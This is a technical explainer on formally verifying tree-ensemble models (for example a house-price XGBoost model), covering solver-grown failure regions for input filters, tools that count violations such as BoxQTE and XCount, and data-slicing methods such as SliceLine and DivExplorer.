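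They expect the pieces beyond an empty strip to be empty fairly often, because those pieces are even further from the original violation. This is only a guess about where to look, and the solver checks every piece before the method discards it.

### Why no violation escapes

The loop ends only when the solver has proved that there are no violations outside the boxes. Within a box, the method discards a piece only after the solver has proved that the piece contains no violations. Every violating input in the domain therefore lies in one of the remaining pieces, all of which the filter blocks. The step size, the starting points and the order of the cuts affect how many harmless inputs the filter blocks, but not whether it blocks every violation.

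This argument depends on the final search because the strips around a box touch only its sides, so they miss violations that lie diagonally beyond a corner or several steps away. Step 1 finds these on the next pass. If someone stops the method early, the boxes found so far are real failure regions, but other violations may remain. Sato and colleagues suggest using inputs from such unfinished boxes as extra training data.

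The proof also covers only the stated domain. Sato and colleagues limited each variable to the range between its smallest and largest values in the training data. A house with a larger living room than any in the data is outside the domain, so the filter needs a separate rule for it. Kumar's proofs for his earthquake model carry the same condition, and he says the model is extrapolating outside the stated bounds. XGBoost uses 32-bit numbers while SMT solvers calculate exactly, so Kumar converted all the thresholds and inputs to 32 bits before running the solver. A filter should round its inputs the same way. Otherwise, an input just outside a box could pass the filter and then cross a threshold when the model rounds it.

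### A filter for the house-price model

Sato and colleagues tested the method on the house-price model from the first section. They set each step to a hundredth of the variable's range, split a box only if it filled at least 10% of the domain's volume, and tried ten orderings of the cuts for each strip. They ran Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, on a desktop computer.

| Property | Result | Solver calls | Total time |
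|---|---|---|---|
| Price at least 500,000 if the living room is 7,000 or more | One range, split into five, with 74% of the original volume | 822 | 1,064 seconds |
| Price above 50,000 | Two ranges, too small to split | 1,097 | 710 seconds |
| Price below 10,000,000 | Proved for the whole domain | 1 | 1.5 seconds |

The method clearly finishes and covers every violation, but it is much less clear whether the resulting filter would be useful, at least for the first property.

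We know from the splitting rule that the first range filled at least 10% of the domain. *Formal Verification of AI Model Bahaviors Trained by XGBoost Machine-learning Method* (Kuruma, Myojin and colleagues, 2022) lists the limits of every input for the same data. Multiplying the widths together gives about 25% of the domain for the first range and about 18% for the five pieces left after splitting. The property applies to only half of the domain, since living rooms in the data range from 290 to 13,540 square feet. The first range therefore covered half of the space where the property applies, and the filter would still refuse 37% of that space.

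The range begins at 6,977 square feet, although the property has no effect below 7,000. Living-room size changes in steps of 133 square feet, and the last step down, from 7,110, overshot the boundary as in the two-tree example. The excess is a trivial part of the volume, and the filter could avoid it by checking the property's condition first.

The main problem is that the box excludes very little. It spans every number of bedrooms, every plot size, and every floor and basement area in the data. It leaves out only houses in the best condition and about a third of the scale for construction grade. One reason may be that each expansion makes the next more likely. Each strip is as wide as the box in the other six variables, so the strips get larger as the box grows. A larger strip is more likely to contain at least one violation, and a single violation is enough for the box to take in the entire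 strip.

The method does better on the second property, where its two ranges together fill only about 0.14% of the domain. Sato and colleagues report that lowering the splitting threshold from 10% to 0.1% cut this volume to about a third. So even these small ranges were mostly harmless space that the default settings had left in.

### How many real houses would the filter refuse?

Sato and colleagues don't report how many houses in their data fall inside any of the ranges, or what share of the remaining volume violates the property. The 74% measures only how much the splitting removed, so the remaining five pieces could consist almost entirely of violations or contain hardly any.

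Volume is a particularly poor guide here because much of it consists of houses that can't exist. For example, Kuruma and colleagues found a violation in a model trained on the same data. The model predicts a price of −223,680 dollars for a house with an 11,105-square-foot living room. But the house has only 5,385 square feet above ground and 75 in the basement, so the living room is about twice as large as the whole house.

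This case is typical of the first range, where a randomly picked point has a roughly 80% chance of having a living room larger than all of the floors and the basement put together. Since nobody will ever submit such inputs, the filter could be much less disruptive than we would expect from the 37% figure. It could also be more disruptive if the few real houses with enormous living rooms are concentrated in the range.

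An engineer could answer both questions in minutes. Running the recorded houses through the filter would show how many it blocks. Running the model on random points from each range would show how much of the range violates the property, and this needs no sale prices. It would also be sensible to give the solver the constraint that a living room can't be larger than the house before growing any boxes. The solver could handle this easily. Without it, one violation by an impossible house in a strip is enough to make the box grow across real houses.

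Someone who can guess a safe condition can also get a usable filter more quickly. Kuruma and colleagues used their earlier tool to prove, in 38 seconds, that the price is always at least 500,000 for houses with a living room of at least 7,000 square feet and a grade of at least 12 out of 13. A filter could accept large houses with those grades and reject all other large houses, with the same guarantee that the property holds for every input it accepts. But it would reject every large house with a grade of 11 or below, many of which may be fine. Growing a box takes far more solver calls but doesn't require anyone to guess the condition.

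### Larger models

Sato and colleagues then varied the number of trees, their depth and the number of inputs, one at a time, and stopped any run that took longer than 24 hours. The table shows some of their results. The trees have depth 3 in rows that list only the number of trees, and there are 100 trees in rows that list only the depth.

| Model | First property | Second property | Third property |
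|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trees, depth 3 | 18 minutes | 12 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| 150 trees | 1.6 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 seconds |
| 200 trees | 7 hours | over 24 hours | 11 minutes |
| 250 trees | 15 hours | over 24 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Depth 4 | 4.7 hours | 15 hours | a few seconds |
| Depth 5 | about 70 hours, with the limit lifted | over 24 hours | 18 seconds |
| Depth 10 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 1.3 hours |

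Tree depth affects the method's running time most. Each extra level can double the number of paths in every tree, while adding trees lengthens the formula only in proportion to their number. For the first two properties, one more level made the method roughly 10 to 100 times slower.

The third property holds in all of these models, so checking it takes only one solver call, and the method could handle up to 320 trees or a depth of up to 14. Finding a region takes hundreds or thousands of calls, so an ensemble can be small enough for the solver to prove the property but much too large for building a filter this way.

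The number of inputs has a more erratic effect. For the first property, the method took 9.5 hours with 13 inputs but 7.5 minutes with 14. With 15 inputs, a single call was enough for each of the first two properties, which means the model didn't violate either of them. Retraining with one more column of data had removed the failures, but they came back with 16 inputs.

Sato and colleagues conclude that the method is practical for fewer than about 200 trees with a depth of less than 5. In the journal version, *Formal Verification of a Decision-Tree Ensemble Model*, Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2020) also identify the number and depth of the trees as the important factors. Taken together, the stated limits are a bit generous, because none of the tests combined 200 trees with a depth of 4, and 100 trees of that depth took 15 hours for the second property. With 190 trees of depth 3, the same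 property exceeded the time limit at the original settings.

Proof times can differ enormously even between models of the same size. Sato and colleagues proved in 1.5 seconds that their model's prices are always below 10,000,000. Kuruma and colleagues' model also has 100 trees with at most eight leaves each and comes from the same housing data, but their earlier tool took 38 minutes to prove the same bound, on a somewhat newer processor. An engineer probably has to try a particular model to find out how long it will take.

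A faster solver would help, since nearly all of the running time goes into solver calls. Sato and colleagues point out that growing and splitting boxes requires nothing specific to tree ensembles, so the solver can be replaced. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* makes this kind of change to a related method, which checks the safety of learned policies for choosing actions. It replaces the method's original solver, built for neural networks, with Veritas, the tree-ensemble tool from the previous section. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that replaces the solver used to grow boxes. The limit of about 200 trees therefore partly reflects what Z3 could do in 2019.

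Another option is to simplify the model before giving it to the solver. Kuruma and colleagues find trees whose leaves all have similar values and replace each one in the formula with a variable that can take any value between its lowest and highest leaf. The simplified model can produce every output that the original can, and some that it can't. If the solver finds no violation in the simplified model, there is none in the original. If it finds one, running the original model on that input shows whether the violation is real. Removing 40 of the 100 trees cut the time for the 10,000,000 limit from 38 minutes to 101 seconds. When they removed one more, the solver found a false violation and the result was inconclusive.

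They used this only to check properties, but it should also work for building a filter. False violations would make some boxes larger than necessary and might create a few that contain only harmless inputs. The filter would still cover every real violation, because the solver's proofs that a piece contains no violations remain valid.

### Trading precision for time

Changing the method's three settings is a more direct way to save time. Larger steps leave fewer strips to check, a higher splitting threshold leaves fewer boxes to split, and trying fewer orders makes each split faster. Sato and colleagues repeated the runs for the second property with steps of a twentieth of each range instead of a hundredth, a splitting threshold of 30% instead of 10%, and five orders instead of ten. The table gives the total volume of the ranges as a share of the domain, calculated from the limits reported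 by Kuruma and colleagues.

| Trees | Time, fine settings | Time, coarse settings | Volume, fine settings | Volume, coarse settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 minutes | 8 minutes | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| 150 | 3.6 hours | 2.8 hours | 5% | 17% |
| 180 | 23.5 hours | 7.6 hours | 17% | 50% |
| 190 | over 24 hours | 11.8 hours | – | 53% |

With the coarse settings, the method finished for models with up to 220 trees, and Sato and colleagues present this as evidence that adjusting the settings can overcome the time limit. It can, but the second property applies to every house, and with 190 trees the ranges add up to about half of the domain. As before, many of the houses in that half are impossible, and the share of real ones is unknown. Still, a filter that covers half of the domain isn't obviously better than an unfinished run.

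With 150 trees, the coarse settings reduced the number of solver calls from 17,887 to 1,208, but the total time fell by only about a fifth because the average call took 8.5 seconds instead of 0.7. The calls probably took longer because a larger strip contains more combinations of leaves for the solver to rule out. With 180 trees, the coarse settings reduced the total time by two-thirds.

Sato and colleagues recommend starting with settings coarse enough for a run to finish comfortably, then refining them gradually while time allows. This is good advice because every completed run produces a filter that covers all the violations, and the engineer can use the smallest filter.

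### Other shapes

Boxes are a compromise, and Sato and colleagues discuss three alternatives. The most precise is to read the exact region from the model. Once the solver has found a violation, we run the model on it and note which path the input takes in each tree. These paths define one of the ensemble's boxes, so their conditions, combined with the property's condition, describe a set of inputs that all violate the property. For the point (5, 8) in the two-tree model, this gives the exact region immediately, and one more solver call proves that there are no other violations, whereas growing the box took more than a dozen calls.

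However, each call finds only one combination of paths. In a real ensemble, a single violating region can consist of very many combinations that differ in just a few trees, and Sato and colleagues consider it impractical to go through them one by one.

A mesh divides the input space into small cells of equal size. The method would start from the cell that contains the first violation and keep adding neighbouring cells that contain violations. The resulting region can follow an L shape or a diagonal strip quite closely, but the number of neighbours to check grows very quickly with the number of inputs. For a cube-shaped region with s inputs and k cells along each side, one round of growth has to check 2s·k^(s−1) cells. With seven inputs and ten cells along each side, that is 14 million solver calls, compared with 14 calls to grow a box of any size by one round. Even at 0.64 seconds per call,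 the fastest average for a property with violations in the original house-price study, one round of growth on the mesh would take more than three months.

The third alternative expands all the variables at once, in both directions, so it needs only one call per round. It is the fastest of the three and by far the least precise. The next table compares all four methods on the two-tree model, with steps of 1 and the same starting points as before. Each cell of the mesh includes its lower edges and excludes its upper ones.

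| Shape | Area refused, original property | Area refused, stricter property |
|---|---|---|
| Actual violations | 12 | 52 |
| Path conditions | 12 | 52 |
| Mesh | 12 | 52 |
| Box | 12 | 70, or 58 after cutting |
| Growing cube | 16 | 100 |

For the stricter property, the cube grows until it covers the whole domain, so the filter would refuse every input. This happens because there are always more violations in some direction, and the cube has to grow in every direction to reach them.

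The mesh does so well here because all the thresholds are whole numbers and the cells line up with them. This suggests a variation on the box method that Sato and colleagues don't discuss: we could move each side of a box from one of the model's thresholds to the next instead of by a fixed step. That would remove the overshoot, though not the harmless space in the corner of an L. The amount of computation might not change much, because the house-price model has at most 100 thresholds per variable on average, about the same as the number of steps that Sato and colleagues used.

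More recent work has returned to exact regions. The enormous number of path combinations matters less if neighbouring ones can be merged. In the stricter example, three combinations make up the L, but two boxes can describe it. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) uses the fact that any tree ensemble can be compressed into an equivalent set of boxes, each labelled with the model's answer. The paper uses these boxes to find the smallest change to an input that would change the answer, but a filter could also use them to refuse any input that falls in a box whose label violates the property.

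*Formal Verification and Summarization of Results for Tree Ensemble Models* (Matsunaga and Yoshimura, 2024) reverses the order of Sato and colleagues' method. It first searches the input space exhaustively to list all the violations, then summarises them as regions. The paper reports that on four datasets this was faster than existing methods and produced better regions. If that holds for large ensembles, there would be little reason to grow boxes from a single point, because a complete list of violations shows which parts of a region are harmless before a box is drawn around it.

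## How much of the input space fails, and can every failing region be listed?

The boxes that Sato and colleagues grow cover every violation but also include harmless inputs, so their total volume is only an upper limit on how much of the input space fails. Two newer tools for tree ensembles give closer figures. BoxQTE lists the failing regions and measures their volume, while XCount counts the failing cells in a grid formed by the model's thresholds. With both tools, accounting for all violations is much harder than finding one.

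### Why counting is harder than finding

A solver can stop at the first violation it finds, but to calculate how much of the input space fails, it has to account for the whole space. Computer scientists separate NP, the class of questions about whether a solution exists, from #P ("sharp P"), the class of questions about how many solutions there are. A fast way to count solutions would also tell us whether one exists, because we could check whether the count is zero. The reverse doesn't seem to hold. Naik and colleagues point out that solvers for yes-or-no logic problems routinely handle millions of variables, while programs that count solutions are much more limited.

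We can show that calculating the exact share of the input space that contains violations is #P-hard for tree ensembles, using a construction by Kantchelian and colleagues in which the ensemble's output is positive exactly when every clause of a 3-SAT problem is true. Suppose there are 20 logical variables, each represented by a number between 0 and 1 that counts as true if it is above 0.5. The thresholds divide the space into 2^20 equal cells, one for each assignment of true and false to the variables. If the output is positive in 3/2^20 of the space, the 3-SAT problem has exactly three solutions. A method that could quickly calculate this share for any ensemble could therefore count the solutions of any 3-SAT problem, which is one of the hardest tasks in #P.

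Listing the ensemble's boxes one by one doesn't avoid this problem, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees. If a property compares two inputs, we even have to consider pairs of boxes.

These results concern exact answers. Running the model on random points easily gives a rough figure. For the two-tree model from the first section, a million points would put the failing share at 12%, give or take about 0.06 percentage points. However, sampling can't prove that a model never fails, it returns scattered points instead of regions, and it can easily miss small regions. A region that covers half of the range of each of 20 variables fills only about a millionth of the space, and a million random points have a 39% chance of missing it.

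### Listing regions with BoxQTE

Zhao and colleagues built BoxQTE for fairness and robustness properties. A model is unfair at an input if changing only a protected attribute, such as race or gender, changes its decision. Their example of a tree ensemble is a loan model with three trees, which uses income (0 to 1,000), age (0 to 100) and race (coded 0 to 4). It grants a loan if the trees' outputs add up to more than zero. All applicants under 50 get a loan. The table shows the sums for applicants aged 50 or over.

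| Income | Race 0 or 1 | Race 2 | Race 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300 | −0.77, refused | −0.62, refused | 0.30, granted |
| 300 to 600 | 0.25, granted | −0.62, refused | 0.30, granted |
| 600 or more | 1.30, granted | 0.43, granted | 0.43, granted |

Every applicant aged 50 or over with an income below 600 would get the opposite decision if they belonged to some other race. This region covers about 30% of the input space. BoxQTE finds regions like this one.

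1. An SMT solver finds a combination of paths that some input can follow. This gives one of the ensemble's boxes. The tool then forbids that combination and asks for another.
2. For each box, the solver looks for partner boxes where the model makes the opposite decision and which an input could reach by changing the protected attribute.
3. For each partner, the tool works out which part of the first box can reach it. Without any tolerance, this is the part that overlaps with the partner in every unprotected variable.
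4. The tool takes the union of these parts and adds its volume to the failing total.

For example, one box contains refused applicants of race 2 with incomes below 600. One partner contains applicants of race 0 or 1 with incomes from 300 to 600, which shows that the model is unfair to applicants in the box with incomes in that range. Another contains applicants of race 3 or 4 with any income below 600, which shows that the model is unfair to everyone in the box. Adding the volumes of these two unfair regions would count applicants with incomes from 300 to 600 twice, so the tool has to use the volume of their union. If it finds the larger partner first, it can skip the smaller one, which adds nothing to the union.

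Users can also allow small differences in the other variables. The tool then widens the partner box by the permitted difference on each side before calculating the overlap. Users can exclude inputs for which the model's confidence is low, too.

If a run stops early, BoxQTE still gives a lower and an upper bound on the share of the space that fails. Let C be the share of the space it has finished checking, and F the share of the space it has found to fail. If we ignore the confidence setting, the true failing share lies between F and F + (1 − C), because anywhere from none to all of the unchecked space may fail. For example, suppose BoxQTE has checked two parts of the loan model's input space. The boxes for people under 50 make up about half of the space and contain no failures. The box for older applicants of race 3 or 4 with incomes below 600 makes up 12% of the space, and the model is unfair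 throughout it. The failing share must then be between 12% and about 50%.

The gap between the bounds is the unchecked share, so it makes sense to check the largest boxes first. In one test, the gap after 250 seconds was 0.014 with this rule and 0.605 without it. The rule made little difference to the time needed to finish.

### Why splitting the space gives only one bound

Zhao and colleagues compared BoxQTE with CegarQuant, whose approach they adapted from two tools for neural networks. CegarQuant starts with the whole input space and uses the solver to check for any violation. If there is none, it marks the region as fair. Otherwise, it splits the region in two and repeats the check on each half.

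On the loan model, if the tool happened to split at age 50, it could mark the younger half of the space as fair. A second split at an income of 600 would add the wealthier older applicants, bringing the fair share to about 70% of the space. Every piece of the remaining 30% contains violations, so the tool could only keep splitting it. It would have proved that at least 70% of the space is fair, but it would have no way to show that the rest isn't.

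Zhao and colleagues tested models with 50 trees of depth 3, trained on five datasets, with a time limit of 600 seconds. They split regions in three ways: in half along a random variable, at one of the model's thresholds, or with a mixture of both. This table shows the results for fairness without any tolerance. The failing shares were calculated from the reported fair shares.

| Data and protected attribute | Failing share | BoxQTE | CegarQuant, splitting at thresholds |
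|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, age | 0.36% | 26 s | 50 s |
| Bank marketing, age | 8.17% | 102 s | 63 s |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 2.85% | 34 s | 11 s |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), gender | 1.46% | 34 s | 5 s |
| German credit, age | 0.04% | 27 s | 44 s |
| German credit, gender | 2.19% | 31 s | unfinished |
| Law students, race | 0.09% | 226 s | 312 s |

(Two of the paper's other tables give the protected attribute for COMPAS and the law students as age instead of race, apparently by mistake.) In three other settings, the model was completely fair and all the methods finished almost immediately.

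BoxQTE's advantage here is modest, and splitting at thresholds was faster on three of the seven. When the other variables may differ by up to 10% of their range, BoxQTE finished in all 15 settings, while CegarQuant finished in none. One likely reason is that the edges of the failing regions no longer coincide with the model's thresholds, so splitting there can't separate fair inputs from unfair ones. Over all 25 settings, BoxQTE took 131 seconds on average and always reached an exact answer. The three versions of CegarQuant finished in 5, 9 and 6 of them.

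The paper also reports average gaps of 0.35 to 0.39 between CegarQuant's bounds, which make the method look less accurate than it was. Its upper bound on the fair share is always 100%, so the gap includes the failing share. For the bank model, the mixed version ended with a gap of 0.08, and 8.17% of the space actually fails. The lower bound was therefore almost exact, though a user had no way to know this.

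Because BoxQTE returns whole regions, it can produce failing inputs in bulk. For age in the German credit data, it took 32 seconds to find the regions and draw almost a million distinct violations from them. The best of four testing tools found 1,930 in an hour. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because BoxQTE could read the trees, while the testing tools only ran the model. But it shows how hard it can be to find inputs in a region that fills 0.04% of the space just by running the model.

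Sato and colleagues considered it impractical to go through path combinations one by one. These results suggest that doing so is feasible for some small ensembles, even with pairs of inputs. It may well be infeasible for larger ones, because the work grows with the number of box pairs and the law-student models already took up to 557 of the permitted 600 seconds.

### Counting cells with XCount

Naik and colleagues study a related question about sensitivity, but they count cells instead of measuring volume. Each threshold in the model becomes a yes-or-no variable, as in the mixed-integer encoding, and each possible combination of answers describes one cell in the threshold grid. The two-tree model has the following nine cells and outputs.

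| | x1 below 4 | x1 from 4 to 7 | x1 at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 at least 6 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| x2 from 3 to 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| x2 below 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

A cell is sensitive to x1 if moving x1 across at most a chosen number of thresholds changes the output by more than a chosen amount. If we allow one threshold and require a change of more than 1.5, every cell except the bottom right one is sensitive, so the count is 8.

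Naik and colleagues turn the trees into decision diagrams so they can count without visiting each cell. A decision diagram branches on yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, like a tree, but stores identical branches only once. Two diagrams can be added or subtracted directly. Naik and colleagues subtract a copy of the model in which x1 has moved, which gives a diagram of the change in output, and then replace each final value with "large enough" or "too small". To count the solutions, they start at the end of the diagram and add up the number below each question, visiting each question once.

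The diagram for the whole ensemble is often too large to build, so XCount creates a separate subproblem for each permitted move of the sensitive variables. In our example, one subproblem compares the left and middle columns, and the other compares the middle and right. Within a subproblem, the position of x1 is fixed, so the tool can delete every branch that this position rules out. It also subtracts the two versions of each tree before adding up the results, which was much faster in the experiments than adding first.

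The first subproblem contains 6 sensitive cells and the second contains 4, but 2 cells in the middle column belong to both, so the total is 8, not 10. XCount corrects for this overlap by keeping a random sample of the sensitive cells it has found.

1. Before adding a new subproblem, it removes any cell from the sample that also belongs to the new one.
2. It then draws cells from the new subproblem at the current sampling rate.
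3. If the sample would become too large, it discards each cell with probability one half and halves the rate.
4. At the end, it divides the size of the sample by the rate.

The first step gives a cell found in several subproblems only one chance to remain in the final sample. Users choose the permitted error and the confidence. For an error of at most 10% with at least 90% confidence, the sample needs at most about 6,600 cells, however many cells are sensitive. Unlike BoxQTE's bounds, this estimate can be wrong by more than 10%, although the probability is small. Where an exact count was available, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it.

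Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 cases from ten datasets. Each case had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. They compared XCount with one large decision diagram and with two general-purpose programs that count solutions to logical formulas, Ganak (exact) and ApproxMC (approximate). The average times below are calculated from their published scores, which penalise unfinished cases.

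| Method | Cases solved | Average time on solved cases |
|---|---|---|
| One large diagram | 153 | 19 seconds |
| ApproxMC | 579 | 5.3 minutes |
| Ganak | 721 | 8.4 minutes |
| XCount | 1,552 | 3 minutes |

XCount solved an order of magnitude more cases than the single diagram, but only about twice as many as Ganak. By this measure, the claim in the paper's introduction that XCount outperforms the other approaches "by an order of magnitude" holds for the single diagram but not for Ganak. XCount failed on just over half of the cases. It solved fewer than half of those where the model had more than 400 thresholds, and the house-price model from earlier sections may have up to 700.

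### The same problem for neural networks

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting violations is also #P-complete for neural networks. Its exact method took more than three hours on small networks with two inputs and didn't finish within 24 hours on networks with five. An approximate method, CountingProVe, took about four hours to estimate, with 99% confidence, that an aircraft collision-avoidance network fails on between 0.45% and 5.01% of the input space. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports testing a million random points for the same network and property. This took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimate of 0.75%, with a sampling error of about 0.02 percentage points. Random sampling is the better choice for someone who needs only the volume of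 a region that isn't tiny.

That second paper mainly presents ε-ProVe, which also locates the regions. It tries 3,500 random points in a region, accepts the region as safe if none fails, and splits it if only some do. For the aircraft network, it took 27 seconds to list 2,462 safe regions covering 97.5% of the space. But it guarantees only that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each region fails, so a filter that accepted these regions could still let violations through. Other researchers approximate the preimage, the set of inputs that lead to a given kind of output. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended this to image-recognition networks, for images partly obscured by stickers or lighting. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) reports that earlier methods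 still have trouble scaling and looks for probabilistic guarantees instead. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate lists of regions while training networks meant to certify a system's safety.

### Volume is not risk

A model that fails on 12% of the input space may fail more or less often than 12% of the time in use. For the two-tree model and its original property, four measures give four different numbers. The last row assumes that 1% of the inputs the model receives in use fall in the failing region.

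| Measure | Failing share | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes of the ensemble | 1 of 7, or 14% | How the trees divide the space |
| Cells of the threshold grid | 1 of 9, or 11% | Extra thresholds |
| Volume | 12% | The range chosen for each variable |
| Probability in use | 1% | Who uses the model, and for what |

Counts of boxes or cells are the hardest to interpret. If retraining added a test at x2 = 8 with the same output on both sides, the model would behave as before, but 2 of 12 cells, or 17%, would now fail. Naik and colleagues dealt with this when they used XCount to compare four models trained with different complexity penalties. They put the thresholds of all four models into one grid before counting, and found that stronger penalties led to fewer sensitive cells at nearly the same accuracy. This use of XCount is sensible, but they also suggest a more doubtful one,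 in which a bank shows a regulator that a credit model is sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. If the cells are large, 1% of them could cover nearly all of the volume, and they could include most of the bank's customers.

Volume depends on the limits of the domain, though not on the grid. If x1 could range up to 20 instead of 10, the same failing region of the same model would be 6% of the space. Volume equals probability only if every input in the domain is equally likely. Marzari and colleagues assume this when they describe the violation rate as a probability of failure, but real applicants aren't spread evenly over all combinations of age and income.

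To estimate the probability, an engineer can sample inputs from actual use and count how many fall in the listed regions, which requires no labels for a property. If 10 of 1,000 inputs fall in them, the share is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Knowing how common each variable's values are separately isn't enough to calculate this share. If 30% of inputs have x1 between 4 and 7, and 40% have x2 at 6 or above, anywhere from none to 30% could have both.

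If 1% of inputs fall in the two-tree model's failing region, a filter on that exact region would send 1% of cases to the fallback, not 12%. Conversely, a region with almost no volume may contain a large share of real inputs. The estimate holds only while the inputs in use resemble the sample. A bank that starts lending to students may get many inputs from a region where it previously had none. Someone trying to fool the model can also pick an input from the failing region every time.

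## How are failing regions found from data and tests?

A solver can only search for failures if it has the model's trees and a property to check. Engineers often have neither. A supplier may keep the model's internals secret, or the engineer may want to know where the model gives wrong answers, which checking a property cannot show. The engineer can instead collect examples of the model's behaviour and work out what the failures have in common. These examples can be existing labelled records or tests that the engineer chooses.

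With labelled records, the usual approach is to search for slices where the model performs poorly. A slice is a subset of the data picked out by one or more simple conditions on the inputs, such as age under 25 and income over 50,000. If the conditions are ranges of numbers, the slice consists of all the records inside a box, and an input filter can use that box directly. The search is difficult because there are so many candidate slices. A table with 14 variables and ten possible values for each has 140 slices with one condition, 9,100 with two and 364,000 with three.

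### Slice Finder and effect size

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built Slice Finder to pick out slices that are large, easy to understand and clearly worse than the rest of the data. It measures the model's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. It then calculates an effect size for each slice:

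effect size = (mean loss in the slice − mean loss outside it) / typical spread of the loss

The typical spread is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Chung and colleagues trained a random forest on about 30,000 census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The mean loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, and the effect size for men was 0.28, which implies a spread in the losses of about 0.68. People in professional occupations had a higher mean loss than men, 0.45, but a smaller effect size, 0.18. Their effect size is smaller because the tool compares each slice with everyone outside it. Men are compared with women, on whom the model does unusually well, while professionals are compared with all other workers, whose mean loss is about 0.33.

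The more thorough of Slice Finder's two search methods works as follows.

1. Divide the numeric variables into ranges and form every slice with one condition.
2. Set aside the slices whose effect size is below a chosen threshold.
3. Test the rest for statistical significance, starting with the largest, and report those that pass.
4. Add one more condition to each slice that hasn't been reported, skipping any that lie inside a reported slice, and go back to step 2. Stop after finding as many slices as the user asked for.

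With a threshold of 0.4, the top result for the census model was married people, with an effect size of 0.58. This slice holds 14,065 people, nearly half of the data, so it does little to locate the failures. Husbands and wives came next, and almost all of them are already in the first slice. The last two slices were much narrower, with 94 and 67 people who reported particular capital gains.

The other method trains a decision tree to separate the model's right and wrong answers and takes slices from its branches. Two of its top five slices for the same model contained only 7 and 5 people. The five-person slice had an effect size of 1.07, well above the threshold for "large", but Chung and colleagues assumed for these experiments that every slice was statistically significant. Five people are too few to justify building a filter without more evidence.

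To check whether the tool finds real problems, Chung and colleagues picked random slices of the data and flipped the labels of half the records in them. The thorough search recovered these slices more accurately than the decision tree, and both did far better than clustering similar records. A decision tree cuts the data into pieces that don't overlap, so it can't return two bad slices that share records.

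### SliceLine and exact search

Slice Finder stops once it has enough slices, so it may never look at the worst ones. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, instead give every slice a score and find the slices with the highest scores:

score = a × (slice error / mean error − 1) − (1 − a) × (n / slice size − 1)

Here n is the number of records, the slice error and the mean error are average errors per record, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The first part raises the score of slices where the model errs more than usual, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The whole dataset always scores 0. The table shows examples for 10,000 records, a mean error of 10% and a = 0.95.

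| Records in the slice | Errors | Error rate | Reward for error | Penalty for size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 4.75 | 4.95 | −0.20 |

The 500-record slice scores highest, although the 2,000-record slice contains more than twice as many errors. SliceLine doesn't return the 100-record slice, even though the model gets most of its records wrong, because it only returns slices with scores above 0. A slice of 100 records would need an error rate above 62% to qualify. An engineer who cares about small regions with very high error rates needs a higher weight. With a = 0.99, the 100-record slice scores 3.96 and the 500-record slice only 1.79.

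The weight must also be above 0.5. At 0.5, a slice would need more errors than the whole dataset to score above 0, and at lower weights it would need even more. The algorithm printed in the paper lists 0.5 as the default, presumably by mistake, since the experiments use 0.95 by default.

SliceLine can search exactly because adding a condition to a slice never increases its size or its number of errors. Suppose one condition covers 2,000 records and 60 errors. At best, adding conditions would keep all 60 errors and shrink the slice to the smallest permitted size, which by default is 1% of the data, or 100 records here. That slice would score −0.20 (last row of the table), so SliceLine can discard every slice that includes this condition without looking at the records again. It can do the same for any condition in this dataset that covers 62 errors or fewer. When a slice has several conditions,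 SliceLine uses the tightest limits among all the larger slices that contain it, so the limits improve as conditions are added.

On census data with 32,561 people, the search ended on its own after 12 of a possible 14 conditions, and no run took longer than 68 seconds. Three larger datasets were harder. In two of them, many columns were strongly correlated, so adding conditions hardly reduced the size of the slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions, and the search is exact only up to that limit. On a cluster of computers, they searched 192 million records for slices with up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. Their experiments measured speed and the sizes and scores of the slices, but not whether an engineer would find those slices useful.

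### DivExplorer and frequent patterns

Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, drop the score and list every slice above a minimum size. Their tool, DivExplorer, uses algorithms that shops use to find products customers often buy together. These algorithms efficiently list all combinations of values that occur in at least a chosen share of records, such as 5%. While counting the records in each combination, DivExplorer also counts the model's errors, which takes hardly any extra time. It then reports each slice's divergence, the difference between its error rate and that of the whole dataset.

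Users can choose which kind of error to search for, such as false positives or false negatives. For example, COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled 8.8% of those who didn't reoffend as high-risk. This false positive rate was 30.8% among African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. The system also missed 70% of all defendants who did reoffend, and 93% of those who were white and over 45.

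Listing every subgroup can show when an added condition cancels out a problem. In a census income model, people with private employers and no capital gains or losses had a false negative rate 17 percentage points above average. Among those who also had a bachelor's degree, the rate was 3 points below average. A filter that rejected the whole group would reject these graduates unnecessarily.

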